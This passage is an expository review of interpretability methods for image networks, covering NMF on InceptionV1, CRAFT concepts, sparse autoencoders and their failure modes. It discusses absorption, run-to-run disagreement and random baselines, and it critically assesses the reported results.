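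SVD has to do this because it first finds the direction that accounts for as much of the table as possible, then the next one perpendicular to it, and so on. Fur and grass overlap by 0.36, so they aren't perpendicular and SVD can't return both. NMF doesn't require perpendicular directions. It can recover fur and grass here because one position contains only fur and another only grass. If every position had some of each, other pairs of directions would fit equally well.

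Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) suits InceptionV1 because it uses no negative numbers, and the network's ReLUs never output any. Since nothing is subtracted, no group can cancel out part of another, and everything in the sum corresponds to something the network responded to. However, SVD always approximates the original table at least as closely as NMF with the same number of groups. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* still uses NMF because its groups "seem more independent and semantically meaningful", a judgment based on experience rather than measurement.

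Hänni and colleagues recommended NMF for layers with no more features than neurons, but layer 4d may well have more. This is less of a problem for a single photograph, because if features are sparse, the dog and the cat will activate only a few of them, and a few groups may be enough.

### Six groups for a dog and a cat

For the dog and the cat, the published code sets the number of groups to six. It orders the groups from left to right by the grid column where each is most active and makes a synthetic picture for each one. It also estimates how much each group raised or lowered the network's raw scores for "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat", before the network turns those scores into probabilities.

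An estimate of this kind is an attribution. It relies on the gradient, which tells how fast a score would rise if one activation increased slightly. The code calculates the gradient for every cell of the block, multiplies it by the group's share of the activation in that cell, and adds up the results:

attribution of group k = Σₚ Σₙ sₚₖ cₖₙ gₚₙ,

where gₚₙ is the gradient for channel n at position p. If a group supplied 2 units of activation to a cell with gradient 0.5 and 1 unit to a cell with gradient −0.2, and nothing elsewhere, its attribution would be 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. The six groups come out as follows, with differences calculated before rounding.

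| Group, left to right | Labrador retriever | Tiger cat | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | −0.51 | 4.25 |
| 2 | 3.76 | −0.31 | 4.07 |
| 3 | −1.20 | −1.98 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| 5 | −0.53 | 1.18 | −1.71 |
| 6 | −2.12 | 0.77 | −2.89 |
| Sum | 4.37 | −0.17 | 4.54 |

Groups 1 and 2 add 7.50 to the Labrador score, and the other four together subtract 3.13. Groups 5 and 6 favour the cat. Group 4 raises both scores by almost the same amount, so it barely affects the choice between them. Group 3 lowers the Labrador score but lowers the cat score more, so it slightly favours the Labrador.

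The attributions don't justify calling groups 1 and 2 "dog" and groups 5 and 6 "cat", since a collar or a lawn could also raise the score for a breed of dog. A name would have to be based on the group's map and its synthetic picture, and interpreting these is uncertain.

The sums in the last row differ from the network's actual scores because the six groups rebuild the activations only approximately, and because the calculation leaves out a constant from fixed offsets in the later layers.

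A bigger problem is that the gradient describes the effect of small changes, while someone who reads that a group contributed 3.75 will probably think the score would drop by 3.75 without it. Pooling can make the estimated and actual drops very different. Suppose a pooling step covers two cells with activations of 5 and 4, and passes on the larger value. Only the larger cell has any gradient, so the linear estimate assigns all 5 units to it and none to the other. But if the larger cell dropped to zero, the step would still pass on 4, a loss of only 1. According to the article, pooling made InceptionV1's gradients noisy. Its maps of attribution by position use smoothed gradients, but the six-group calculation uses the raw ones.

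*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes attribution as safe between neighbouring layers, where the relation is close to linear. Over longer distances, such as the three Inception modules between 4d and the scores, the credit a group receives can depend on the order in which one adds the groups. The article reports that attributions from late layers to the output were much more consistent than attributions to pixels, and says the order probably doesn't dominate. One could check the six numbers directly by removing each group from the activations, running the rest of the network and measuring how the scores change, but the published output doesn't include such a run.

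A person has to choose the number of groups, and the same code uses six for the dog and the cat but five for a picture of flowers. With too few groups, unrelated things have to share one, and with too many, a single thing may split in two. NMF also fits the activations without measuring their effect on the output, so a group can be large and still hardly affect the Labrador score. According to the article, one could instead factorize the gradients to find groups that would change the network's answer, or the attributions to find groups that caused it.

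The most serious limit for the hypothesis is that each photograph needs its own groups, whereas a feature is supposed to keep the same direction from picture to picture. For example, if the only fur in a photograph is on the dog's ears, a single group for fur and ears will fit that photograph well but will be wrong for a dog with fur elsewhere. The six groups summarize one photograph and may or may not coincide with features.

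### From one photograph to a whole breed

Factorizing many photographs together can give directions that hold for more than one. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) does this for one class at a time, mostly with a version of ResNet-50. For the English springer, a spaniel, the method starts with all the photographs that the network classifies as English springers, including any it gets wrong, because the aim is to explain the network.

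The method then cuts crops out of these photographs, enlarges each to full picture size and runs the network on it. It averages the activations over all positions to get one vector per crop. The large table now has one row per crop instead of one per position, and NMF splits it into 25 directions, which Fel and colleagues call concepts. The crops with the highest coefficients for a direction show what it responds to. For the English springer, Fel and colleagues describe three of these sets of crops as eyes, nose and fluffy ears.

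The 25 directions also apply to new photographs. With these held fixed, a standard calculation finds the non-negative amounts of each whose sum is closest to the new photograph's activation vector. The claim about springers is riskier, and so more interesting, than the one about the dog and the cat, because the directions have to fit photographs that weren't used to choose them.

To check whether any sorting method would group crops of ears together just because they look alike, the researchers repeated the procedure on a ResNet-50 with random weights, using photographs of chain saws. The groups were then based mainly on colour. So similar-looking crops are not enough to produce part features, and the network must also be trained.

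CRAFT also replaces linear attribution. It multiplies the coefficients by random numbers between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations from the result, runs the rest of the network and records the class score, many times over. The importance of concept i is its total Sobol index,

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all concepts except i)] / Var(Y),

where Y is the score. In words, it is the average variation that remains when every other concept stays fixed, as a share of the total variation. If the score were 3m₁ + m₂, with m₁ and m₂ the two random numbers, concept 1 would account for 9/10 of the variation and concept 2 for 1/10.

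This captures the effect of large changes, which the gradient misses in the pooling example, and it counts concepts that matter only in combination with others. But a share of variation has no sign, so a group like number 6 could rank as important without any indication that it lowered the Labrador score, by an estimated 2.12. When the researchers removed concepts from 100,000 ImageNet photographs, starting with the most important, the class score fell faster with the Sobol ranking than with a gradient-based ranking.

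The choice of layer also matters. Near the output, the network has to group all springers together and separate them from other classes, which tends to blend their parts. If the crops for a concept seem to have nothing in common, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients and factorizes their activations in an earlier layer to get sub-concepts.

### Whether people can use the groups

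Fel and colleagues tested whether people found the concepts coherent, using 36 participants who work in machine learning and 37 who don't. Each trial showed five crops from one class, four of them from the same concept, and the participant had to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time, but the experts were right in 70 percent of trials and the non-experts in 61 percent. With sub-concepts, the figures rose to 75 and 67 percent, though only the non-experts' improvement was significant. People evidently see that the crops belong together, but as in the two-photograph task, they may not know which shared property the network responds to.

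A more demanding experiment tested whether the concepts help people predict a network's answers. In each of three rounds, participants saw five photographs with the network's answer and an explanation, then predicted its answers for seven new photographs without explanations. One task used a husky-versus-wolf classifier with a hidden bias, another used leaves that are hard for non-experts to tell apart, and the third used two species of fox. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three rounds. The heatmap column shows the best of six methods that only mark which pixels mattered.

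| Task | No explanation | Best heatmap | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 61.6 percent | 82.5 percent | 94.5 percent |
| Leaves | 75.2 percent | 85.0 percent | 86.1 percent |
| Red fox or kit fox | 59.9 percent | 60.0 percent | 52.2 percent |

The husky result is impressive, although the groups were small, with 32 people using CRAFT. The researchers list new participants only for CRAFT and other concept-based methods, so the first two columns seem to come from an earlier experiment with the same design. Differences between the groups could therefore account for part of the gap. On the leaves, CRAFT did only slightly better than the best heatmap.

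With the foxes, people who saw CRAFT's explanations did worse than people who saw none, and not much better than chance. No method clearly helped on this task. A list of parts may be most useful when the network relies on something a person would notice once it was pointed out, as with a bias, and least useful when two animals share all their parts and differ in the details. If so, such a list would be less useful for dog photographs, because many of ImageNet's breeds are as hard to tell apart as the foxes.

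Fel and colleagues acknowledge that some concepts are hard to label and that looking at crops can encourage people to see what they expect. They also warn that NMF may have several equally good solutions, though their results varied little between runs. A class with few photographs may not provide enough crops for a useful set of concepts.

### A thousand classes, one at a time

The LENS Project, a website from the same group of researchers, applies CRAFT to a ResNet-50 for all 1,000 ImageNet classes and shows the ten most important concepts for each class, with synthetic pictures and crops. It gives each concept's importance as a percentage of the total class score over all pictures that the network assigned to the class.

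Such percentages are easier to defend than the six attributions for the dog and the cat. As the LENS Project's *LENS Method* explains, the factorization uses the network's last layer, where the class score is a linear function of the activations. If a photograph contains an amount u of a concept, and one unit of the concept adds w to the score, its contribution is u × w. No pooling remains after this layer, so the pooling problem disappears, and the main error left is whatever NMF failed to rebuild. But according to CRAFT's own account, parts should also be most thoroughly blended in this layer, so the website measures contributions most precisely where a concept is least likely to be just an ear or just a nose.

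The page for *English springer (217)* has ten unnamed concepts, numbered 0 to 9, so the visitor has to decide from the pictures whether one of them is an ear. It also lists ten similar concepts shared with other classes. They overlap because the method treats each class separately. If several breeds have similar noses, it has to find a nose direction for each breed, and nothing ensures that these directions match. Sparse autoencoders avoid the duplication by learning a single dictionary for photographs of every class.

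## Learning one dictionary of features for all images

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a single dictionary of directions for all images. If the method succeeds, a spaniel's nose and a husky's nose share the same entry, and a researcher who has worked out what that entry means can reuse it on other photographs.

### Why the dictionary is larger than the layer

Even without a separate nose for every breed, the list of features would probably be longer than the number of neurons. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that far more things can appear in photographs than a layer has neurons. A network that represents most of them needs superposition, so an analysis with no more directions than neurons would have to lump some of them together. Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, gives conditions for recovering a long list of numbers,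 nearly all of them zero, from a shorter list of their weighted sums. Here the coefficients are the long list and the activation vector is the short one.

The argument assumes that activations add up. Klindt and colleagues tested this by running a photograph of a dog, one of a cat and one of both animals through a vision transformer. The sum of the first two activation vectors was close to the third. Ten further examples gave a similar, statistically significant result, while adding up raw pixels did not. These results are what additivity predicts, though ten examples are few, and two separate animals are probably an easier case than the fur and nose of one dog.

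### Coding and rebuilding one patch

An SAE is a small network with two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector **a** into a long list of coefficients **z**, and the decoder turns the coefficients back into an approximation **â** of the original:

**z** = ReLU(**Ea** + **e**)

**â** = **Dz** + **d**

**E** and **D** are tables of weights, and **e** and **d** are fixed offsets. Each column of **D** is the direction of one feature, so the second line is the same sum of features as before, plus an offset. Training uses millions of activation vectors, with no labels for fur or any other feature. It adjusts all the weights until **â** is close to **a** and most of the coefficients are zero.

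Suppose an invented layer has two neurons and three features: fur (1, 0), grass (0, 1) and car wheel (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder uses these three directions as its weights, with no offsets. A patch at the edge of the dog, with 2 of fur and 1 of grass, has the activation vector (2, 1). The encoder calculates 2 for fur, 1 for grass and −2 for the wheel, and the ReLU changes the −2 to zero. The decoder adds 2 × (1, 0) and 1 × (0, 1) to get (2, 1) back.

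| Patch | Activation vector | Fur | Grass | Wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of fur, 1 of grass | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 of wheel | (−0.6, −0.8) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 of fur, 1 of wheel | (1.4, −0.8) | 1.4 | 0 | 0 |

In the last patch, the encoder underestimates the fur and misses the wheel. A slower search for the best non-negative sum would find 2 for fur and 1 for the wheel. An encoder estimates the amounts in a single step, which is fast enough for billions of patches but only approximates that search.

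Accurate rebuilding is not enough, because (2, 1) is also exactly 2.6 of fur, 1.8 of grass and 1 of wheel. To rule out such sums, the simplest kind of SAE adds a penalty on the coefficients and minimises

‖**a** − **â**‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …),

where the first term is the squared error and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.2, the sum without a wheel costs 0.6 and the sum with a wheel costs 1.08. But coefficients of 1.9 and 0.9 cost only 0.58, less than the correct 2 and 1. So the penalty removes the imaginary wheel and also shrinks every coefficient that remains.

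The top-K rule avoids the shrinkage by dropping the penalty. It keeps the K largest coefficients for each patch and sets the rest to zero. With K = 2 it gets the example exactly right, and with K = 1 it loses the grass. A fixed K gives a patch of empty sky as many features as a dog's face, so BatchTopK instead limits the total number of features across a batch of patches, which lets some patches use more than others. Matryoshka SAEs, named after the nested dolls, are also trained to rebuild the activations from only the first part of the dictionary, and again from a larger part that contains it, which encourages general features to come first.

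SAEs first became popular in work on language models. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used one to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer.

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) studies a small ConvNeXt that sorts photographs of aircraft into 70 families. The network's last convolutional stage has 7 × 7 positions and 768 channels, so each photograph supplies 49 activation vectors. Sharma trained an SAE with 8,192 features on these vectors, using a ReLU and the sparsity penalty. The SAE captures 99.8 percent of the variation in activations from new photographs. We can learn little about the features from this figure, because an autoencoder of that size could copy its input perfectly if nothing forced it to be sparse.

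To find out what the features respond to, Sharma looked at the 50 patches that activated each one most, then chose eight features for closer study, partly because they were easy to interpret. One responds mainly to the windows of business jets and another to the windows of airliners. A third responds mainly to rear landing gear and sometimes to the area around the engine, but only on the Boeing 737. These are recognisable parts, but they are tied to particular aircraft. A dictionary for dogs could likewise have separate features for a spaniel's ear and a beagle's ear, which a single dictionary was supposed to avoid.

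### The missing curve detectors

InceptionV1's best-understood neurons detect curves. Each responds to curves in a particular orientation, but some orientations have no neuron. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used SAEs to look for curve detectors for the missing orientations. The SAEs covered five early layers, up to 3b, and had two to eight times as many features as inputs. Gorton sampled ten positions from each training photograph, favouring those with strong activations to avoid using most of the computing time on plain backgrounds.

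Gorton then showed the network artificial curves of many orientations and radii. Some of the SAE's features closely matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to orientations missing among those neurons. This is stronger evidence than a set of attractive example images, because the angle of a curve can be measured. The result also shows that studying InceptionV1's neurons one by one could miss features that the network has.

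In one of Gorton's examples, neuron 376 in layer 3b responds to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side. The SAE appears to split it into a general boundary detector and a detector for fur boundaries in the same orientation. So fur is in the dictionary, but as an edge at a certain angle, which few people would call a part of a dog.

Another neuron in 3b responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE split it into two ordinary curve detectors and a third feature that still responded to both orientations. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the method and trained two more SAEs with a stronger penalty. The third feature became weaker and the two curve detectors became stronger. This supports the suspicion, but it also means that the dictionary's contents depend on a setting the researcher chooses.

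Gorton presents these results as examples, not as a systematic survey of the dictionaries. The SAEs for 3a and 3b each covered only one branch of their layer, the channels with a 3×3 window in 3a and those with a 5×5 window in 3b. Using an SAE for the whole of 3b, Gorton later found that many features probably spread across branches. Even the feature most concentrated in the 5×5 branch had only about 80 percent of its positive weight there. The curve detectors are still valid, but the original SAEs could not have found features that combine branches. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) continues this work with the top-K rule.

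### Does each feature have one meaning?

With thousands of features, nobody can look at all the exemplars. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, propose a score that a computer can calculate. Their idea is that a feature with one meaning should be active on photographs that resemble one another. For every pair of photographs *n* and *m*, a separate network, DINOv2, supplies a similarity sₙₘ. The pair's weight rₙₘ is the product of the feature's activations on the two photographs, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The score is then the weighted average

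MS = Σ rₙₘsₙₘ / Σ rₙₘ.

The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. That would give any rarely active feature a score close to zero, which doesn't fit the reported scores of up to 1.00. One of the features with a score of about 0.9 is for close-up pictures of koalas.

Pach and colleagues trained SAEs on CLIP, a vision transformer that learned from pictures and their captions. Most features scored higher than CLIP's own neurons, even when the SAE had no more features than the layer had neurons. Sparsity therefore does some of the work by itself. It has a price, as their results for CLIP's last layer show:

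| Features allowed per image (K) | Variation captured | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.3 percent | 0.37 |
| 10 | 60.6 percent | 0.19 |
| 20 | 66.8 percent | 0.16 |
| 50 | 74.9 percent | 0.07 |
| No SAE | 100 percent | 0.01 |

The dictionaries whose features have the most uniform exemplars leave out most of what the layer contains.

To check the score against human judgment, the researchers showed people two sets of 16 pictures, each set from one feature or neuron, and asked which set looked more similar and focused on the same thing. They collected answers to 1,000 such questions from 71 people. The majority answer matched the score 79 percent of the time. Agreement was little better than chance when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, but rose above 90 percent for large differences.

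So the score ranks sets of pictures roughly as people do, but it's less convincing as a comparison between features and neurons. CLIP's neurons all score almost exactly 0.0135, with a spread of only 0.0003. We would expect this if a neuron's rescaled activation is middling for nearly every photograph, because the score would then be close to the average similarity of all pairs, however similar the photographs that activate the neuron most are.

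The score is also weak evidence about features for parts such as noses and fur. Most of these SAEs were trained on CLIP's class token, an extra vector that collects information about the whole picture and doesn't correspond to any patch. The score is based on similarity between whole pictures, so a feature for koalas can score very high, while a perfectly consistent feature for noses would score lower if the noses belonged to different animals in different surroundings.

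Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, compared how interpretable people find features and neurons. They trained top-K SAEs on every layer of three vision transformers: CLIP, DINOv2 and a network trained on labelled pictures. For each layer, raters judged whether each of 640 displays of exemplars was interpretable, without knowing which came from features and which from neurons. The raters were the researchers themselves and 16 people recruited from outside the field. Both groups found features clearly more interpretable than neurons in all layers.

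Kim and colleagues then described about 6,600 features by hand. Early layers mostly have features for colours, lines and other small patterns, while features for object parts and whole objects become more common in later layers. In the network trained on labelled pictures, a feature in layer 5 responds to the foreheads of animals of various species, however different they look. This is the kind of part feature the hypothesis predicts. The same network has a set of curve detectors that together cover all angles, like the completed set in InceptionV1.

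Features in the middle layers were harder to interpret than those in early or late ones. Some responded to the narrow space between two objects, or to vanishing points. Some early features also don't fit the phrase "at this part of the picture" well. One detects L-shaped corners that line up with the grid of patches, but does not activate when the same corner falls across several patches. A convolutional channel is much less likely to miss such a corner because it moves its window in small steps.

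### A dictionary of 32,000 features

DINOv2 learned from pictures alone, so nothing in its training singled out dogs. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained an SAE with 32,000 features on one version of it, about 42 for each of the 768 numbers in an activation vector. This version cuts a picture into 256 patches and adds one class token and four register tokens, which don't correspond to any location in the picture. The SAE uses eight features on average for each of these 261 vectors, so a photograph of a dog becomes about 2,100 coefficients, out of more than eight million that could have been active. The reconstruction captures over 88 percent of the variation. Ordinary SAEs can give different features each time they are trained, so this one restricts every direction to a mixture of real activation vectors.

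The researchers calculated how much each feature contributed to linear read-outs for three tasks. The tasks relied on largely different features.

Classification used the widest range of features. For many ImageNet classes, one of the most important features was active on the object and another was active everywhere except on the object. Fel and colleagues call the second kind "Elsewhere" features. These features disappear when the researchers mask out the object, so they are not simply background detectors. In a picture of a rabbit, activity at a patch seems to mean that the image contains a rabbit, but not at that patch. The researchers say the network may instead be spreading its evidence for the rabbit over the surroundings.

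For segmentation, which means dividing a picture into labelled regions, the 50 most important features were all active along the outlines of objects, such as the edges of animal ears, towers or the spines of sea urchins. The features for the third task, estimating how far away things are, fell into three main groups: those for lines of perspective, those for shadows and soft changes of light, and those for changes between coarse and fine texture.

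Many of these features would not belong in a list of a dog's parts. If the dog photograph works like the rabbit one, some of the coefficients on the lawn indicate a dog next to it rather than grass. An animal's ear can be represented by a feature for an outline that it shares with a tower. In a blog post about the same study, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) also report hundreds of features for properties of the whole picture, such as lighting, motion blur and artistic style. These features are active only on the register tokens, which have no location in the picture.

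Sparsity also has exceptions. Three features were weakly active almost everywhere and encoded the patch's position. The researchers take this and other irregularities as a reason to question whether features are directions.

### Where a feature is active and what activates it

The "Elsewhere" features show why a feature's location can mislead. Transformers mix information between patches in a step called attention, so after a few layers the vector for a patch of lawn can contain a lot of information about the dog. A map of a feature's coefficients shows where the network stores information, which may not be where it came from in the image.

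Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, trained Matryoshka SAEs on the layers of a CLIP model. For a patch where a feature is strongly active, they use an attribution method to estimate how much each patch of the original picture contributed to that activation. In one example, a feature they call "Despair" is most active on a patch of background floor, so someone labelling it from that patch would see only floor. The attribution points to some spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and the feature is active only when a frowning face appears as well. Another feature seems at first to respond to an open mouth but also requires eyes and a nose, so they call it "roaring face".

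They tested the attributions by starting with a blank picture and putting the original patches back one at a time. The feature's activation recovered faster when they added patches in order of attribution than when they started with the patches where it had been most active. This held in all the layers they report, though the advantage was modest for features that were active in the expected place. A few patches on a blank background look unlike any photograph, so the test can't show exactly what happens in a normal picture, but this limitation applies to both orders.

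Han and colleagues looked through the first 100 features in each layer and counted those that were active somewhere other than their apparent cause. They found few before layer 9, all belonging to the class token. The number rose in later layers to about 14 in layer 22, including features for "knight in armour" and "three". They acknowledge that the count depends on one team's judgment of a small sample.

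Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, automated this for every feature. They point out that a feature labelled "dog" may combine evidence from the whole animal or respond mainly to a local texture such as fur. To tell local features from global ones, they make two crops of the same photograph, one shifted one patch down and to the right. Nearly all the patches appear in both crops with identical pixels but at different positions in the grid. The crops otherwise differ only in a thin strip at the border. A feature that depends on a patch's content should stay with that patch, while one that depends on the wider context may move to a different one.

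Ro and colleagues measure the jump with the earth mover's distance, which is the least movement needed to turn one map of the feature's activity into the other. Each movement is counted as the share of activity moved times the distance it moves. They divide the total by the diagonal of the shared area and average the result over the five photographs that activate the feature most. In the smallest CLIP model, the shared area is 13 by 13 patches, with a diagonal of 18.4. If all of a feature's activity moved three patches to the side, its score would be 3 / 18.4, or about 0.16. Features that score above 0.14 in that model are counted as global. They set a different threshold for each model, at a gap in the distribution of scores between a large group of stable features and the rest.

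They then removed each group's contribution from the patch vectors and trained new linear classifiers on what was left. The last three columns give ImageNet accuracy in percent.

| CLIP model | Features | Global features | Original | Without global | Without local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/16 | 24,576 | 7,247 (29 percent) | 74.8 | 75.5 | 64.9 |
| L/14 | 32,768 | 4,881 (15 percent) | 80.8 | 81.3 | 78.3 |
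| L/14, larger pictures | 32,768 | 10,445 (32 percent) | 80.7 | 82.1 | 82.9 |

Removing the global features never hurt classification. Removing the local ones hurt it in the first two models but, surprisingly, improved it in the third. The segmentation results were clearer. The B/16 model's score for matching the true regions fell from 25.9 to 11.7 out of 100 without local features, but was 26.0 without global ones. The other two models also lost much of their score without local features. A task that involves locating what is in an image evidently relies on features that stay in place.

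In B/16, the global features are active mainly on a few patches with unusually large activation vectors. Earlier work found that such patches often lie in plain background areas and hold information about the whole picture instead of their own contents. In a photo of a dog on a lawn, this would be another reason to distrust a strong response on empty grass.

Most features in all three models passed the test, so the position of a coefficient is usually tied to something at that position. But the test doesn't show whether a "dog fur" feature needs only the fur, because both crops contain almost the entire dog. A feature that is active on fur only when a dog's head is also visible would stay on the fur in both crops and count as local. "Roaring face" could pass too, even though it depends on several parts of the face at once. To find out whether fur alone is enough, one would have to trace the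 feature's causes, as Han and colleagues do, or cover the rest of the dog and see whether the feature stays active.

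## Whether the split into features is unique and complete

A dictionary can rebuild an activation exactly and still split it differently from the way the network does. In the three-neuron example, a position in the dog photograph had 2 of fur, 1 of grass and 0.5 of nose, which gave the activation (1.9, 1.8, 1.2). Suppose a dictionary also contains a direction for "dog on a lawn". To get it, add the fur and grass directions and divide by 1.649, which brings the length back to one:

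(0.8, 1.2, 0.8) / 1.649 ≈ (0.485, 0.728, 0.485).

One unit of fur plus one unit of grass now equals 1.649 units of the "dog on a lawn" feature, so there are two ways to write the same activation.

| | Fur | Grass | Dog on a lawn | Nose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| With the composite | 1 | 0 | 1.649 | 0.5 | 3.149 |

Both sums are exact and have three terms. The simplest kind of sparse autoencoder (SAE) penalizes the total of the coefficients, so it favors the second sum, whose total is smaller, even if the network computed fur and grass separately. The top-K rule limits only the number of terms, so it favors neither sum here. But where fur and grass are present in equal amounts, it favors the composite, which needs one term instead of the two needed for separate features.

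As in the example, merging any two different directions of length one into a single entry lowers the penalty when both features are present in equal amounts, because the sum of the directions is always shorter than 2. The reduction is even larger for perpendicular directions, whose sum has a length of about 1.414.

### Composition, splitting and absorption

Composition means that a dictionary has one entry for several features that often occur together, such as a dog on a lawn. Whether this happens depends on the training photographs. A dictionary with entries only for fur, nose and dog on a lawn can't describe an empty lawn, because that would take 1.649 times the composite entry minus 1 times the fur entry, and coefficients can't be negative. The dictionary therefore needs an entry for grass if the photographs include enough empty lawns, but not if every lawn has a dog on it.

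A dictionary with room for a fourth entry can include both "grass" and "dog on a lawn". In the second sum above, the coefficient for grass is zero although the photograph contains grass. This is a different problem, called absorption, in which a more specific entry takes over part of a general one, leaving the general entry inactive in some of the cases it should cover. Someone who labelled the second entry "grass" from pictures of empty lawns would wrongly conclude that there is no grass under the dog.

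Splitting happens when a feature that has one entry in a small dictionary gets two or more in a larger one, as when "fur" becomes "long fur" and "short fur". Neither version is obviously wrong, but they give different counts of the features in the photograph.

*A is for Absorption* (2024) measured splitting and absorption in SAEs trained on language models, using features for the first letter of a word. To detect a split, the researchers tried to recognise words beginning with a given letter using the best single entry, then the best two. The second entry helped a lot for L, so the dictionary had split that feature, but it made little difference for N. Splitting and absorption were both more common in sparser SAEs, and absorption was also more common in SAEs with larger dictionaries. The same test would work for fur, given photographs with labels for where the fur is.

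A larger dictionary can contain more composites as well as finer features, so enlarging it may not break everything down into its smallest parts. Leask (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested this on language models by training a second SAE on the dictionary directions of the first. Entries in large dictionaries were often combinations of entries in smaller ones, much as dog on a lawn is a combination of fur and grass.

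### Training the same dictionary twice

If there were one correct list of features and SAEs found it, two training runs should produce the same list. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same language model activations and changed only the random starting values. Two SAEs with 131,000 entries each, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 percent of their features. SAEs with the top-K rule varied more between runs than those with the older penalty, even at the same sparsity.

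Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, found much the same in image networks. They paired the entries of two dictionaries to maximize the average similarity between partners, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. The table shows results for DINOv2 with dictionaries of 2,000 entries. Convex NMF is a variant of non-negative matrix factorization that also works on activations with negative numbers.

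| Method | Agreement between runs | Variation captured |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with the top-K rule | 0.54 | 89.5 percent |
| SAE with a penalty | 0.71 | 83.9 percent |
| Convex NMF | 0.93 | 55.5 percent |
| Relaxed Archetypal SAE | 0.93 | 89.3 percent |

Fel and colleagues take an agreement of about 0.5 to mean that, to a first approximation, half the features reappear in a new run and the other half are replaced by unrelated ones. The average alone can't establish this, since it would also be about 0.5 if every feature had turned by 60 degrees. But they give an example of a feature with no counterpart. In one run, the second most important feature for "rabbit" had a similarity of only 0.58 with its closest match in another run.

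Each direction in the Archetypal SAE, in the last row, has to be a mixture of real activation vectors, as in the 32,000-feature dictionary for DINOv2. An ordinary SAE can place its directions anywhere, including where no photograph produces an activation. There are too many activation vectors to use them all, so the researchers group them into 32,000 clusters and mix the cluster averages instead. The relaxed version also allows a small deviation from these mixtures, which brings reconstruction back to the level of an ordinary SAE.

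This makes the dictionary much more reproducible, but doesn't show that it is correct, since a method that always returned the same arbitrary list would score a perfect 1. The published pseudocode also starts each entry at one of the cluster averages, in order. Runs that share the averages therefore share a starting point, which may account for some of the agreement.

Better evidence for the method comes from a test with known answers. The researchers made collages of four objects, such as different gems, ran them through image networks, and trained dictionaries with one entry per kind of object. They checked how accurately the best entry for each object indicated whether that object was in the picture. For DINOv2, the top-K SAE was right 81 percent of the time and the relaxed Archetypal SAE 94 percent. The 81 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because the sets had between 9 and 20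 kinds of object, and always answering "absent" would be right 56 to 80 percent of the time. The restriction seems to help recover real objects, at least when they are separate things and their number is known in advance. Parts of the same animal, such as fur and noses, are harder to recover, but on ordinary photographs the method also separated rabbits' ears, faces and paws more clearly than a top-K SAE did.

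Another possible reason for disagreement is too little training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples of a language model's activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. With 5 million activations, 2 percent of the features closely matched the reference, and with 50 million, 29 percent did. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations accurately long before its features stabilize, so reconstruction is a poor guide to whether the features are the right ones.

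### Random directions as a baseline

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs that reconstruct activations well also find the correct features. They created artificial activations of 100 numbers each by combining about 20 of 3,200 random directions at a time, and gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all features were equally common, three of the four types of SAE captured about 67 percent of the variation but recovered almost none of the true directions. BatchTopK, one of the three, found close matches for only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth type, which used the plain top-K rule, recovered 99.9 percent of the directions.

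In a more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. All four types of SAE captured 71 percent of the variation, but the top-K SAE recovered only 43 percent of the features and the others 7 to 9 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. If the same is true of image networks, a dictionary is more likely to contain a feature for fur than one for a rare marking on a single breed.

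The true features of a real network are unknown, so for language models the researchers compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs that were deliberately restricted in what they could learn. In the first kind, the dictionary directions were fixed at random. In the second, the directions could change but had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. In the third, the encoder's weights stayed random, so chance largely decided what activated each feature. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on one layer of Gemma 2 2B.

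| | Trained normally | Directions near random | Directions random | Encoder random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation captured | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Recognising a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

A language model also wrote a description of each feature, and a second model used the description to predict which texts would activate the feature. The predictions were right 90 percent of the time for the normal SAE and 88 percent of the time for the SAE with near-random directions.

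Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the handicapped SAEs match the normal ones, and that good scores therefore can't prove an SAE has found meaningful features. The second conclusion is well supported, but "match" is a slight overstatement, because no single handicapped SAE does as well as the normal ones on every measure. Across three layers of two models, the normal SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variation captured, in 21 of 30 for recognising concepts and in 20 of 30 for changing facts.

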